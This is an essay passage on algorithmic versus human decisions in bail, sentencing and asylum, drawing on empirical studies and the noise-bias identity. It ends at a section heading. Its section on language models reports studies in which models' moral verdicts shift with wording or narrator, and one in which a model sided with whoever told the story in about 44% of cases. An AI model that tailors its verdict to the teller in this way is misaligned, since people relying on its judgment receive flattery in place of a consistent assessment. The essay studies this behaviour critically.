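Police in the United States arrest over 10 million people a year. Soon after each arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, where the average stay in New York City is about two months. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) chose to study this decision in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* because the law makes it depend on a forecast, not on whether the defendant is guilty. Most American jurisdictions ask judges to consider both the risk that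 a defendant will miss court and the risk of a new arrest, but New York law tells them to consider only the first.

The researchers had records of 758,027 people arrested in the city between 2008 and 2013. Their model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small flow charts that each correct some of the errors of the earlier ones. It used facts the judge also had, such as the current charge and the criminal record, but not race. It estimated each defendant's probability of missing court if released. The researchers tested it on defendants whose records they had not used to train it.

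Many of the judges' decisions did not fit the model's forecasts. The model gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of missing court, yet judges released almost half of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, so it seems unlikely that the judges knew something that made these particular people safe.

The judges could also have seen the risk and accepted it, because they set a high threshold for detention. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. In New York, cases go to whichever judge is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If they differ only in how much risk they accept, the strict judge should jail everyone the lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release.

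Strict judges did not detain defendants in order of predicted risk. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group could have drawn all its extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but drew only a third from them. Compared with the most lenient group, stricter judges jailed an extra 13 defendants in every 100 and cut missed court dates by 18.7%. Following the order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same cut by jailing an extra 6.3 in every 100.

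This is the most secure part of the study because it uses the recorded behaviour of people whom lenient judges released. The better-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision. It jails some people whom the judges released and releases some whom they jailed, and nobody knows what the second group would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, still treats it as a central difficulty in comparing AI systems with human deciders, since the data come from the decisions the system is meant to improve.

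To estimate whether a jailed burglary suspect with two convictions would have come to court, Kleinberg and colleagues looked at released burglary suspects with similar records. This method underestimates his risk of missing court if the judge jailed him for a good reason that the file omits, such as his having told the court he was leaving the state. The researchers therefore tried fairly extreme assumptions about how much judges know beyond the file, and the results stayed qualitatively similar.

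In the version published in 2018, the simulation produced 24.7% less "crime", meaning missed court dates, with the same number of people in jail, or 41.9% fewer people in jail with the same amount of "crime". Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, counting new arrests as well as missed dates, and found a similar pattern.

They add in a footnote that they are not proposing to let algorithms decide. They expect courts to use such a model as an aid, and note that judges may not follow it. The simulation therefore shows how much decisions could improve, which is more than a court should expect from giving its judges the tool.

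Both results hold one quantity fixed, so neither requires deciding how many missed court dates must be prevented to justify jailing one more person. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, finds no fault with this reasoning but points out that it doesn't settle how much crime prevention would justify a given amount of detention. He contrasts it with a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a certain time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people that dangerous. If they are right, the New York judges were jailing far too many people, and an algorithm that matched their detention rate would do the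 same.

### Whether the gains came at the expense of other aims

An algorithm designed to improve one outcome can do so by making others worse. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for two such harms, the first to racial equality. Their model did not use race, but it used information correlated with race, so it might have reduced crime by jailing more Black and Hispanic defendants. In the simulation, a suitably designed release rule reduced crime, the number of people in jail and racial disparities at the same time.

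The researchers also considered whether judges care more about some crimes than others. A judge might ignore the statute, release a man who will probably miss court and jail one who might kill somebody. An algorithm trained on missed court dates would look better than that judge while making the city more dangerous. But the algorithm's simulated releases reduced every type of crime, including the most serious violence, because people who miss court are also more likely to commit other offences. When the researchers trained a model on violent crime instead, it cut murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3% without increasing detention.

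The algorithm did better than the judges on missed court dates, violence and racial disparity, so people can prefer it without deciding how much each outcome matters relative to the others. People in Denver could likewise prefer the new bullet to the old one without assigning weights.

This is good evidence for premise 2 in the case of bail, and stronger than most discussions of omitted aims suggest. But it covers only the aims on the list. The paper mentions that jail can also harm a defendant's family, reduce later employment and make a finding of guilt more likely. These harms are much worse for some defendants than for others, but counting people in jail gives every detention the same weight.

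### A model of the judges that beat the judges

To find out why the judges forecast badly, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judge's decision from the same facts about each defendant, without using what the defendant did later. They then released defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of being released by a judge. This produced much better results than the judges' actual decisions.

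Departing from their own usual pattern made the judges' forecasts worse, even though judges see and hear things that are not in the file. If they had used this extra information well, those departures should have improved their forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever moved the judges in those cases, perhaps their mood or the defendant's appearance, was noise. Psychologists call the technique *judgmental bootstrapping*, and Dawes wrote about it in 1971.

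The conclusion depends on bail law. Suppose a judge releases two defendants she would usually detain, one because she slept badly and the other because the defendant's daughter is in hospital. If both defendants miss court, both releases appear in the data as the same mistake. New York law does not allow the judge to consider the daughter, so counting the second release as a mistake is defensible there. At sentencing, mercy may be a proper reason, but the same method would treat it as noise.

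### Judges who overrule a risk tool

The New York judges did not have the researchers' model. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who saw a risk tool's recommendation and could overrule it. The data come from a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the country to adopt such a tool. Judges there often overrule it, both to release defendants and to detain them. By law, they must consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

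The design separates a judge's skill from her leniency. Suppose she releases 80 of every 100 defendants. Angelova and colleagues compare the misconduct rate of those 80 with the rate if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If she overrules the tool only because she wants to release more people than it recommends, the two rates will match. If her 80 have a higher rate, she has chosen whom to release less well than the tool would have.

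Some of the 80 with the lowest scores will be people she jailed, so the selective labels problem applies here too. Among defendants below a given score, some judges release nearly everyone and others release fewer. Because cases were again assigned to judges almost at random, the researchers could compare misconduct across these judges and extend the trend to estimate how much there would be if a judge released the whole group.

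On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random when to override it. The 10% who did better than the tool were no more experienced than their colleagues and had similar politics, but were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues tested in two ways whether the weaker judges were pursuing something other than low misconduct. First, they changed the definition of misconduct, counting only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and then weighting each type by its harm to society. Second, they compared defendants within groups. If a judge deliberately spares the young and accepts more missed hearings as a result, the judge will seem a poor forecaster when one compares young defendants with old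 ones, but not when one compares young defendants with each other. The results were similar under every definition and within groups divided by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge.

This rules out many excuses, but not an aim that depends on something the researchers' data didn't record, such as whether the defendant cares for a sick parent. Angelova and colleagues say their method requires the decision maker's objective to be "both known and well measured". Bail law comes close to meeting that condition. Sentencing does not, so the finding that 90% of judges did worse than a tool has no obvious counterpart there.

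Angelova and colleagues also built one model of the stronger judges' decisions and another of the weaker judges'. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as in New York, but the stronger judges did considerably better than theirs, which suggests that they were learning something useful in the courtroom. In a survey about cash bail decisions, the stronger judges said they gave more importance to mental health, addiction and money, while the weaker judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while awaiting trial, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

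The stronger judges were also much more likely than the others to make release conditional on counselling or addiction treatment. A risk score forecasts what a defendant will do if released, but not whether treatment would change that. Part of these judges' skill may therefore lie in considering more than the choice between release and detention, which is the only choice the tool was built to inform.

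### When the target is not the purpose

Bail law specifies the outcome to forecast, but for most other decisions the people who build a tool have to choose one. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues including Narayanan, argues that this choice usually goes wrong. *Predictive optimization* is their term for using machine learning to forecast something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the forecast. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 examples and studied eight of the most consequential.

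"Against Predictive Optimization" lists seven recurring flaws, one of which is a mismatch between what the decision maker cares about and what the model predicts. For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps a county in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for mistreating a child. The model predicts whether, within two years, the child will enter foster care or be the subject of several more reports, rather than mistreatment itself, which nobody can observe directly.

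Foster placements and reports are both things adults do when they suspect harm, so a child counts as endangered if a neighbour keeps phoning the county, but as safe if nobody notices the child's injuries. Wang and colleagues add that the training data come from public services such as subsidised therapy, so the county knows much less about families who pay for help privately. The tool can also change the outcome it predicts, since an investigation may lead to a foster placement that would not otherwise have happened. A tool could therefore predict placements and reports very accurately and still predict harm to children poorly.

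Another example from health care is ImpactPro, a program sold by Optum that helps hospitals choose which patients at high medical risk should get extra care. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and others, which found that the program was meant to identify patients with great health needs but instead predicted what their care would cost. Cost is a poor proxy for need when some people have trouble getting care. Two women might have equally severe heart failure. One lives near a hospital and sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other can't get time off work and rarely sees a doctor, so her care costs $2,000. A perfect forecast of costs would rank the first woman far higher, although the second needs extra care at least as much.

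Choosing a target is difficult even when everyone agrees on the purpose. Someone who wants to forecast crime can train a model on arrests, but police arrest some people on mistaken suspicions, and the model will learn to reproduce those mistakes. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) uses convictions instead, because a court has examined the evidence. The paper acknowledges that convictions miss undetected crimes and crimes for which nobody was convicted. The two targets misclassify different people, and a model's accuracy at predicting either one cannot show which better represents crime.

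This complaint applies less to the New York study, because courts record missed dates directly. But the statute is about flight, and failure to appear covers both someone who misses the bus and turns up the next morning and someone who leaves the country.

Better data can repair some of these gaps. A hospital could replace cost with a count of each patient's chronic illnesses, and the two women with heart failure would then be rated equally. An omitted aim is harder to fix. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) notes that courts already use factual forecasts of reoffending to help make normative judgments about bail, sentencing and probation, but adding more data to such a forecast would not make it a measure of what a person deserves.

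Sometimes the problem appears only once people know about the measure. An American proposal for allocating donated kidneys would have scored patients by how many years of life they were likely to gain from a transplant. Younger patients tend to gain more. Wang and colleagues explain that people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to look after them, since losing them sooner would have improved their chance of a transplant. This was one reason the proposal was rejected. The survival forecast might have been excellent, but it didn't predict how people would behave under a rule that used it.

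Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate unless a developer can show otherwise. They use "illegitimate" only to mean that a tool does not achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its makers claim for it. This leaves open whether a tool that did achieve them would have a right to decide. They also offer campaigners and officials a rubric of 27 questions to put to developers, with two to five on each flaw. A developer without satisfactory answers should not be allowed to go ahead.

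Wang and colleagues assessed eight tools for seven flaws, and for 34 of the 56 pairs they had only partial or circumstantial evidence. For three tools, they had concrete evidence that the predicted outcome didn't match the tool's purpose: ImpactPro, the Allegheny tool and COMPAS, a risk tool used in criminal courts. They attribute many of the gaps in evidence to secretive companies and a shortage of research. That explanation is plausible, and it is a reason to make developers answer questions. But the case against the whole category still rests partly on the expectation that the less-studied tools resemble the well-studied ones.

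### People use proxies too

The best reply to this critique is that people cannot observe the real purpose either. The Allegheny caseworker who reads a report about a child has not seen the mistreatment, so she goes by the number of earlier calls, the tone of the report and what happened in the last similar case. An employer interviewing a salesman judges his conversation as a stand-in for his sales. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, in that people can decide without stating their goals even vaguely. Several of the proxies that the weaker judges in Angelova's study relied on were bad.

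Predicting a proxy is not enough to disqualify a tool. Its proxy would also have to serve the purpose less well than whatever the person uses. It is hard to show which serves the purpose better, because a direct comparison needs a measure of the purpose, and if one existed, the developers could have used it as the target. For example, comparing ImpactPro's cost forecasts with doctors' forecasts would not show which of them is better at finding the patients in most need.

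People have one advantage in that they can start making a decision before their aims are complete. Narayanan draws here on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials usually compare particular policies rather than agreeing on their values first, and that they often agree a policy is good without agreeing on what it is good for. A typical algorithm needs its goal specified at the start and gives no weight to anything the goal omits. A caseworker may hesitate to send investigators to a family on the day of a funeral even if she has never listed her aims.

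Narayanan thinks this has already changed how doctors allocate organs. Allocation involves many values, including how many lives or years of life a transplant program saves and whether some patients have a stronger claim than others. He argues that algorithms have favoured total benefit, and that this large shift in medical ethics has happened with little public awareness or debate. The strength of a patient's claim is harder to write down as a goal than a total of life-years.

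But a stated goal is also easier to challenge. ImpactPro had a definite target, health costs, so Obermeyer and his colleagues could identify it and object to it. Once they had identified it, the problem was easy to see. If a thousand doctors had each quietly favored patients who already saw specialists, that preference would have been much harder to discover. Narayanan similarly argues that researchers can measure bias more easily in one central system than in many scattered human decisions. The caseworker's unlisted aims may include prejudices as well as tact, and she may be unaware of both.

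### Twenty-five missed hearings and ten parents

Omitting an aim can reverse the result of an accuracy study. Suppose 1,000 defendants appear in a court where the law, unlike New York's, lets judges consider a defendant's family. The judges jail 200 people and release 800, of whom 145 miss court. A tool that also jails 200 would have released a different group of 800, of whom only 120 would have missed court. The study reports that the tool would reduce missed dates by 25, or 17%, without jailing more people.

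The study has no data on defendants' children, but the judges see them because families come to court. The judges have been releasing some risky defendants who have small children at home. They jailed 15 such parents, whereas the tool would have jailed 25.

Both methods jail 200 people, so the ordinary harm of detention is the same. The tool leads to 25 fewer missed court dates but jails ten more parents, which does additional harm, mostly to children. The tool is therefore better if the additional harm of jailing one parent is less than the harm of 2.5 missed dates. People will probably side with the judges if they think of a missed date as a wasted morning for a clerk and two witnesses, but they may not if they think of a trial that collapses because the accused has vanished.

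No accuracy study supplies that comparison. A larger sample would make the figure of 25 more certain, and a better tool might prevent 40 missed dates and raise the break-even point to four. Neither would show how bad it is for a three-year-old to lose a parent for two months. The method that Angelova and colleagues used would rate these judges as worse than the tool, which is accurate with respect to missed court dates, because the judges release the same number of people and more of those people miss court.

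The court could also change the tool's list by releasing ten of the 25 parents on it and jailing the ten riskiest people the tool would have released. Suppose the ten parents each have a 50% risk of missing court and their replacements each have a 40% risk. Releasing the parents adds five missed dates on average, and jailing the replacements prevents four, so the total rises from 120 to 121. The court would then jail 15 parents, as the judges did, with 24 fewer missed dates than under the judges.

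This arrangement is better than the judges' decisions for anyone who cares about missed dates or about parents. It is also better than the unaided tool for anyone who thinks the additional harm of jailing a parent outweighs a tenth of a missed date, since the ten releases led to one missed date in total. People who would have argued indefinitely over a threshold of 2.5 missed dates may easily agree that the harm exceeds 0.1. This is an example of the separate weighing described in premise 2 when all goes well.

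This works here because the aim is easy to name and a clerk can ask each defendant about children. The judges must also overrule the tool only for this reason. If they also release people who seem sincere and jail people from out of state, the evidence from the mid-Atlantic city suggests that most of them will lose some of the 24. A court could guard against this by writing the exception into its rules and requiring judges to record that there is a small child at home before they depart from the list.

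Such a rule can include only aims that somebody has thought of. If nobody in this court had ever mentioned children, the rule would have no exception for parents, and the court's reports would show only that fewer people were missing hearings.

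## Whether human inconsistency is an error when no right answer is known

Experts predict less accurately than formulas partly because they give different answers to the same case. If judges also do this when sentencing, the same fault is damaging decisions reserved for humans, as premise 3 says. Researchers can test for it without knowing the right sentence, by giving several judges the same file. Inconsistency is therefore the strongest ground for extending the evidence on forecasting to decisions with no known right answer.

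### Fifty judges and the same files

In the spring of 1974, the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont tested how much their sentences for the same defendants would differ. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), 50 judges sentenced up to 30 defendants on paper, using presentence reports, which probation officers write about convicted people. Twenty of the reports were real, with names and dates changed, and represented the courts' ordinary cases. Earlier studies had compared judges who sentenced different people, so it was hard to tell whether differences in sentences came from the judges or the cases.

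In the first case, the lightest sentence was 3 years in prison and the heaviest was 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The other judges also differed widely. Of the 45 sentences that the researchers could rank, 12 were for 15 years or more and 12 were for 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant at all. Experienced judges disagreed as much as newer ones. Parole would have reduced the differences somewhat, since the defendant in the first case would have become eligible after one year under the lightest sentence and after six years and eight months under the heaviest.

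More recent court records also show large differences between judges. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from a research centre at Syracuse University, covers 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 people between 2016 and 2020. TRAC found that judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more in half of the 159 courthouses and matched exactly in only seven. The judges sentenced different people, so differences between their cases may explain some of the variation.

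### What a model of a judge keeps

One way to make a person's judgments consistent is to replace the person with a *model of the judge*, like the one Kleinberg and colleagues built for the New York bail judges. To model an admissions tutor, researchers find the weights on test scores, grades and other information that best match the tutor's past ratings. They do not need to know how the students turned out, so Dawes suggested the method for choosing graduate students by their long-term professional fulfilment, which nobody can define well and which would take at least 20 years to observe.

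In 1971, Dawes explained why a model that copies a person's judgments can predict better than that person. Someone may follow sound principles but apply them unevenly because of tiredness, a headache or an unusually strong previous applicant. The model applies the same principles consistently. In one study, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten facts about each. A model of each student's predictions was more accurate than the student in all 80 cases.

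A year later, Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, quoted his own explanation and added, "I was wrong." At his request, an assistant had built 10,000 formulas for each set of data, with weights that were random except that each fact had to count in the right direction. The table gives the average correlation between each method's forecasts and the outcome.

| Task | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
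|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling neurosis from psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by students at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Faculty ratings of students at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Scores that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

The models of people beat the people in all five rows, but in four of them the random formulas did about as well as the models, or better. All the formulas were consistent and counted the facts in the right direction, and that seems to have been enough. Dawes admitted he was still reluctant to give up the idea that a model distils an expert's skill.

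These results support the claim that inconsistency makes forecasts worse, but they give little reason to think a model of a sentencing judge would preserve her wisdom, since the experts' own weights added so little here. Rough weights that are good enough for forecasting may not be good enough for weighing values, as in Denver. Without a known outcome like those in the table, researchers can show that the model of a judge is more consistent than she is, but not that it decides better.

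### The arithmetic of bias and noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the general case against inconsistency. Their case relies on an identity that Kahneman explains in an interview, Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*: mean squared error = bias squared + noise squared. *Mean squared error* is the average squared distance between the judgments and the right answer. *Bias* is the distance between the average judgment and the right answer. Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments, so noise squared is their variance, the average squared distance from their own mean.

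Let each judge's sentence be *x*, the mean of the sentences *m* and the right sentence *t*. Each error, *x* − *t*, is the sum of *x* − *m* and *m* − *t*. Squaring this sum gives the two squares plus 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*). That last term averages to zero, because the distances above and below a mean cancel out. This leaves

average of (*x* − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*x* − *m*)².

The last part does not contain *t*, so we can calculate it without knowing the right sentence. Suppose three judges read the same file and give 12, 24 and 48 months. The mean is 28 months. The sentences differ from the mean by −16, −4 and 20, and the squares of these differences (256, 16 and 400) average 224. If all three judges gave 28 months instead, the error would fall by 224 whatever the right sentence was.

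| Right sentence (months) | Error if the judges give 12, 24 and 48 | Error if all give 28 | Error if all give 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 288 | 64 | 784 |
| 28 | 224 | 0 | 400 |
| 40 | 368 | 144 | 64 |
| 60 | 1,248 | 1,024 | 144 |

The guarantee applies to the judges' mean. A uniform sentence of 48 months is just as consistent, but if the right sentence is 20 months, its squared error is 784, against an average of 288 for the three judges who disagree. It beats them only if the right sentence is above 32.4 months, and knowing that requires some idea of the right answer. The identity therefore supports an algorithm that reproduces the average of what judges would do, but it doesn't support consistent algorithms in general. It equally supports having three judges read each file and averaging their sentences, which requires only simple arithmetic.

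Kahneman and his co-authors recommend that organizations start with a *noise audit*, in which several employees judge the same realistic case. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters' figures to vary by about 10%, but an audit found about 55%. For simple judgments, Kahneman suggests a rule or an algorithm. For judges, he suggests a more disciplined routine of assessing each aspect of a case separately and forming an overall impression only at the end. He told Nesterak that the aim is to reduce noise while keeping human judgment, so he stops well short of the transfer argument. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) makes a stronger case for algorithms in government agencies, arguing that they have no noise and may have less bias, though he also warns that they can perpetuate discrimination.

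### When the average is no improvement

Even the guarantee for the mean depends on how one measures error. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones that add up to the same total. Suppose instead that a miss of 48 months is four times as bad as a miss of 12. If the right sentence is 60 months, the three judges miss by 48, 36 and 12 months, an average of 32. A uniform sentence of 28 months, their mean, also misses by 32. Averaging doesn't reduce the error in this case because all three judges are too lenient.

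Averaging judges' sentences can be worse than letting the judges disagree. Suppose one judge would give a man probation and another would give him two years in prison. The average is a year in prison, but he will lose his job and his flat if he goes to prison at all. If probation is right, he has an even chance of getting it when either judge is equally likely to hear his case, but no chance under the average. This problem may be common, given how often the judges in 1974 disagreed about whether to imprison someone.

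Asylum decisions have no midpoint, since the applicant either gets protection or doesn't. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges. As in the bail studies, cases within each court go to judges almost at random. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

Suppose one judge in three would grant a woman's asylum claim. If she is a genuine refugee, random assignment to a judge gives her a one-in-three chance of protection, and a rule that copies the majority gives her none. If she isn't, the rule avoids a mistake that one judge in three would have made. Uniformity reduces error here only when the majority is right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be the fair one and the court's average may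 be wrong.

### Whether the variation is unwanted

Variation counts as noise only if it is unwanted. Kahneman accepts that nobody wants film reviewers to be identical, and says his concern is with organizations that want to speak with one voice. Whether a court should speak with one voice about punishment is disputed. If informed, reasonable judges disagree about what a crime deserves, there may be no single right sentence. In that case, *t* has no value and the identity cannot be applied.

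A defender of uniformity can reasonably reply that each judge can use her own *t*. If the most lenient judge thinks 12 months is right, then by her standard the three sentences have an error of 480 and a uniform 28 months has an error of 256. For the judge who thinks 48 months is right, the figures are 624 and 400. Both should prefer the compromise to a system where the sentence depends on which judge a defendant happens to get, even if they never agree on what the crime deserves.

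The reply assumes that each judge thinks one sentence is right and that others get worse with the square of their distance from it. A judge might instead think that any sentence from 12 to 48 months is defensible and that none in that range is better than another, much as Raz and Chang argue about choices between careers. On that view, none of the three judges has made an error, so there is no error for averaging to remove.

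If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances but the court's rota gives them different judges and one serves four times as long, the one serving longer can still fairly object to the unequal treatment, even if both sentences are defensible. In 1940, Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, told Congress that it was repugnant to justice for a judgment to depend on which judge happened to hear the case. This is a reason for consistency even when no right answer is known. But it doesn't determine what the uniform sentence should be, since any single length, such as 48 months for everyone, would remove the inequality. Guidelines could also reduce the inequality without an algorithm.

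How much of the variation comes from principled disagreement is partly an empirical question. Almost all the judges in 1974 were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, and Partridge and Eldridge could find no pattern that explained it. If the judges had divided into a severe school and a lenient one, we would expect the same judges to be severe in case after case. Partridge and Eldridge also wrote two versions of each of ten further files, differing in one respect, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or gone to trial. The judges disagreed about how some of these features should affect the sentence, but this disagreement did not noticeably increase the spread of sentences.

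This makes it likely that much of the variation was noise. But each judge sentenced each file only once, so the study could not distinguish the effects of a bad morning from settled views about tax fraud or heroin that a judge's colleagues don't share. Repeating the exercise some months later would have helped, because a judge who gives the same file 12 months in March and 48 in September can't easily attribute the difference to her philosophy of punishment.

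Some variation that looks like a clash of values may be a disagreement about facts. In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates were fairly similar for most nationalities in the study, but for Indian applicants they ranged from 3% to 88%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that the officers may have disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or how much fraud. Better information might reduce such disagreement.

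### One rule for every case

When many people decide separately, some will avoid any given mistake. Suppose 1,000 refugees have similar, valid claims, and 40% of judges would grant each one. Assigning judges at random protects about 400 refugees, while a single rule protects all 1,000 or none. If the rule has a 40% chance of being right, the expected number protected is the same, but a mistake leaves everyone unprotected, including the 400 or so whom individual judges would have protected.

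Mistakes in a uniform rule can also be harder to detect. Researchers could check the New York bail judges' decisions only because some judges were more lenient than others. If every judge had followed one rule, nobody could have learned how the people it jailed would have behaved if released. But once someone finds a fault in a single rule, one amendment corrects it everywhere, which is much quicker than persuading 225 judges. The danger of a shared mistake therefore depends heavily on whether anyone is testing the rule, for instance through appeals.

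Another argument for variation is that discretion lets the law change. The first judge to send a drug addict to treatment instead of prison departs from usual practice, and her decision would be noise in a model of past sentences. If her colleagues read her reasons and follow her, treatment becomes the new practice, whereas a model built from sentences passed in 1974 would keep reproducing that year's practice.

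The argument justifies only departures with reasons that others can examine, and these are a small part of the variation among judges. If a judge adds four years to a sentence without explaining why, her colleagues learn nothing from it. A court could use a common starting point and require written reasons for departing from it. Legislatures can also change the law without waiting for a judge to depart from it.

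Enforcing consistency can also do harm. In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, a reply to *Refugee Roulette*, the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky asks whether asylum decisions can be made consistent without sacrificing too much. According to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008), he concluded that unequal justice is sometimes better than the alternatives. He feared that politicians would respond to the disparities by firing judges whose decisions were unusual, which would damage the independence of the rest. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also rejected quotas, and recommended better training and stronger appeals.

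Federal judges in the United States had to follow sentencing guidelines until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Kahneman says that noise then returned roughly to its level before the guidelines, and that judges were happier because they believe they should rely on their individual sense of justice.

### Language models on moral cases

A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same facts, but the answer of a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) may depend on how the facts are worded. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested this with moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes one study with 22 dilemmas and 285 Americans, and a second with 490 people. When a dilemma set costs and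 benefits against a moral rule, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. A preference for harm through inaction over harm through action is called *omission bias*.

All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was put, a tendency people did not show. Suppose someone asks whether a nurse should report a colleague's mistake, and then whether she should keep quiet about it. A model that answers "no" both times has recommended silence and then reporting. Omission bias is a shared error in Kahneman's identity, so averaging many runs of a model would not remove it. The preference for "no" is easier to deal with, since a user can ask the question both ways and see whether the answers conflict.

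Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold up.

Newer models seem to give more consistent verdicts when a scenario is reworded, though the evidence is thin. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of differently worded scenarios. Each gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs, but with only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. When only the demographic details of the people involved changed, GPT-5.5's verdict varied in two of ten scenarios, or one of ten when it reasoned at length before answering.

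Changing who tells the story affects language models' moral verdicts more than superficial edits do. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Sachdeva, 2026) tested models on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Superficial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is little more than chance variation, since 4% to 13% changed when the models were given the same text again. Changing the point of view but not the content changed 24.3%. The unstable verdicts were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, the cases most like reserved decisions. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) changed only the framing of the prompt and found contradiction rates from nearly zero to 78%.

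Sunstein's claim that algorithms have no noise does not extend to language models without further proof. In court, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer describe the same events from different points of view, and a probation officer may write a third account. A program sensitive to point of view could treat two identical crimes differently because different people wrote them up.

Developers can train a model to be more consistent, but the result may be no wiser. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself gave firm verdicts that stayed stable when the material was reordered. However, its acceptance of the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. When a conflict was presented from each side in turn, the model agreed with whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before the training and 44.0% afterwards.

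## Comparing AI and human judges when the standard is disputed

Training can make a model's moral verdicts more consistent, but without a standard nobody can say whether the verdicts have become better. Premise 4 of the transfer argument assumes that such a standard exists. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago, gave language models the same legal cases that federal judges had decided in earlier experiments. Whether the models or the judges did better depends on what a good judge does, and informed people disagree about that.

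### Disputed standards and hard-to-measure ones

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described concepts whose proper use is itself in dispute, such as art, democracy and social justice. He imagined a sport in which the champions are the team that plays best, whatever the score. Each team has its own style, which its supporters think is how the game should be played. Supporters of different teams can watch every match and still disagree about who the champions are. Gallie thought such a dispute could be genuine even if argument never settles it, because each side has respectable reasons. He also required the sides to share some original example or tradition, because without one they may just be using the same word for different things.

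A standard can be hard to measure without being disputed. Allegheny County cannot observe what happens to children at home, but nearly everyone agrees that a screening tool should find children who are being abused. If officials could see into every home, they could tell which of two tools did this better. By contrast, two lawyers could know everything about a lawsuit, including what happened to both parties afterwards, and still disagree about whether the judge decided it well. One might think she should have applied the rule, while the other might think she should have refused to because it was unjust.

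Lawyers know this dispute as formalism against realism, which Coan and Surden describe as a spectrum in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*. In their terms, formalists emphasize how far the law determines the answer, and realists emphasize how often it doesn't, which leaves a role for moral or political judgment. Formalists and realists also agree on a good deal, since neither would defend a judge who takes bribes or misreads the evidence. So some comparisons are possible even when the standard is disputed. A decider who does better by every standard that reasonable people hold is better, much as some of the Denver bullets were worse on every count. Comparison becomes difficult when the standards rank two deciders in opposite orders.

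### A war-crimes appeal

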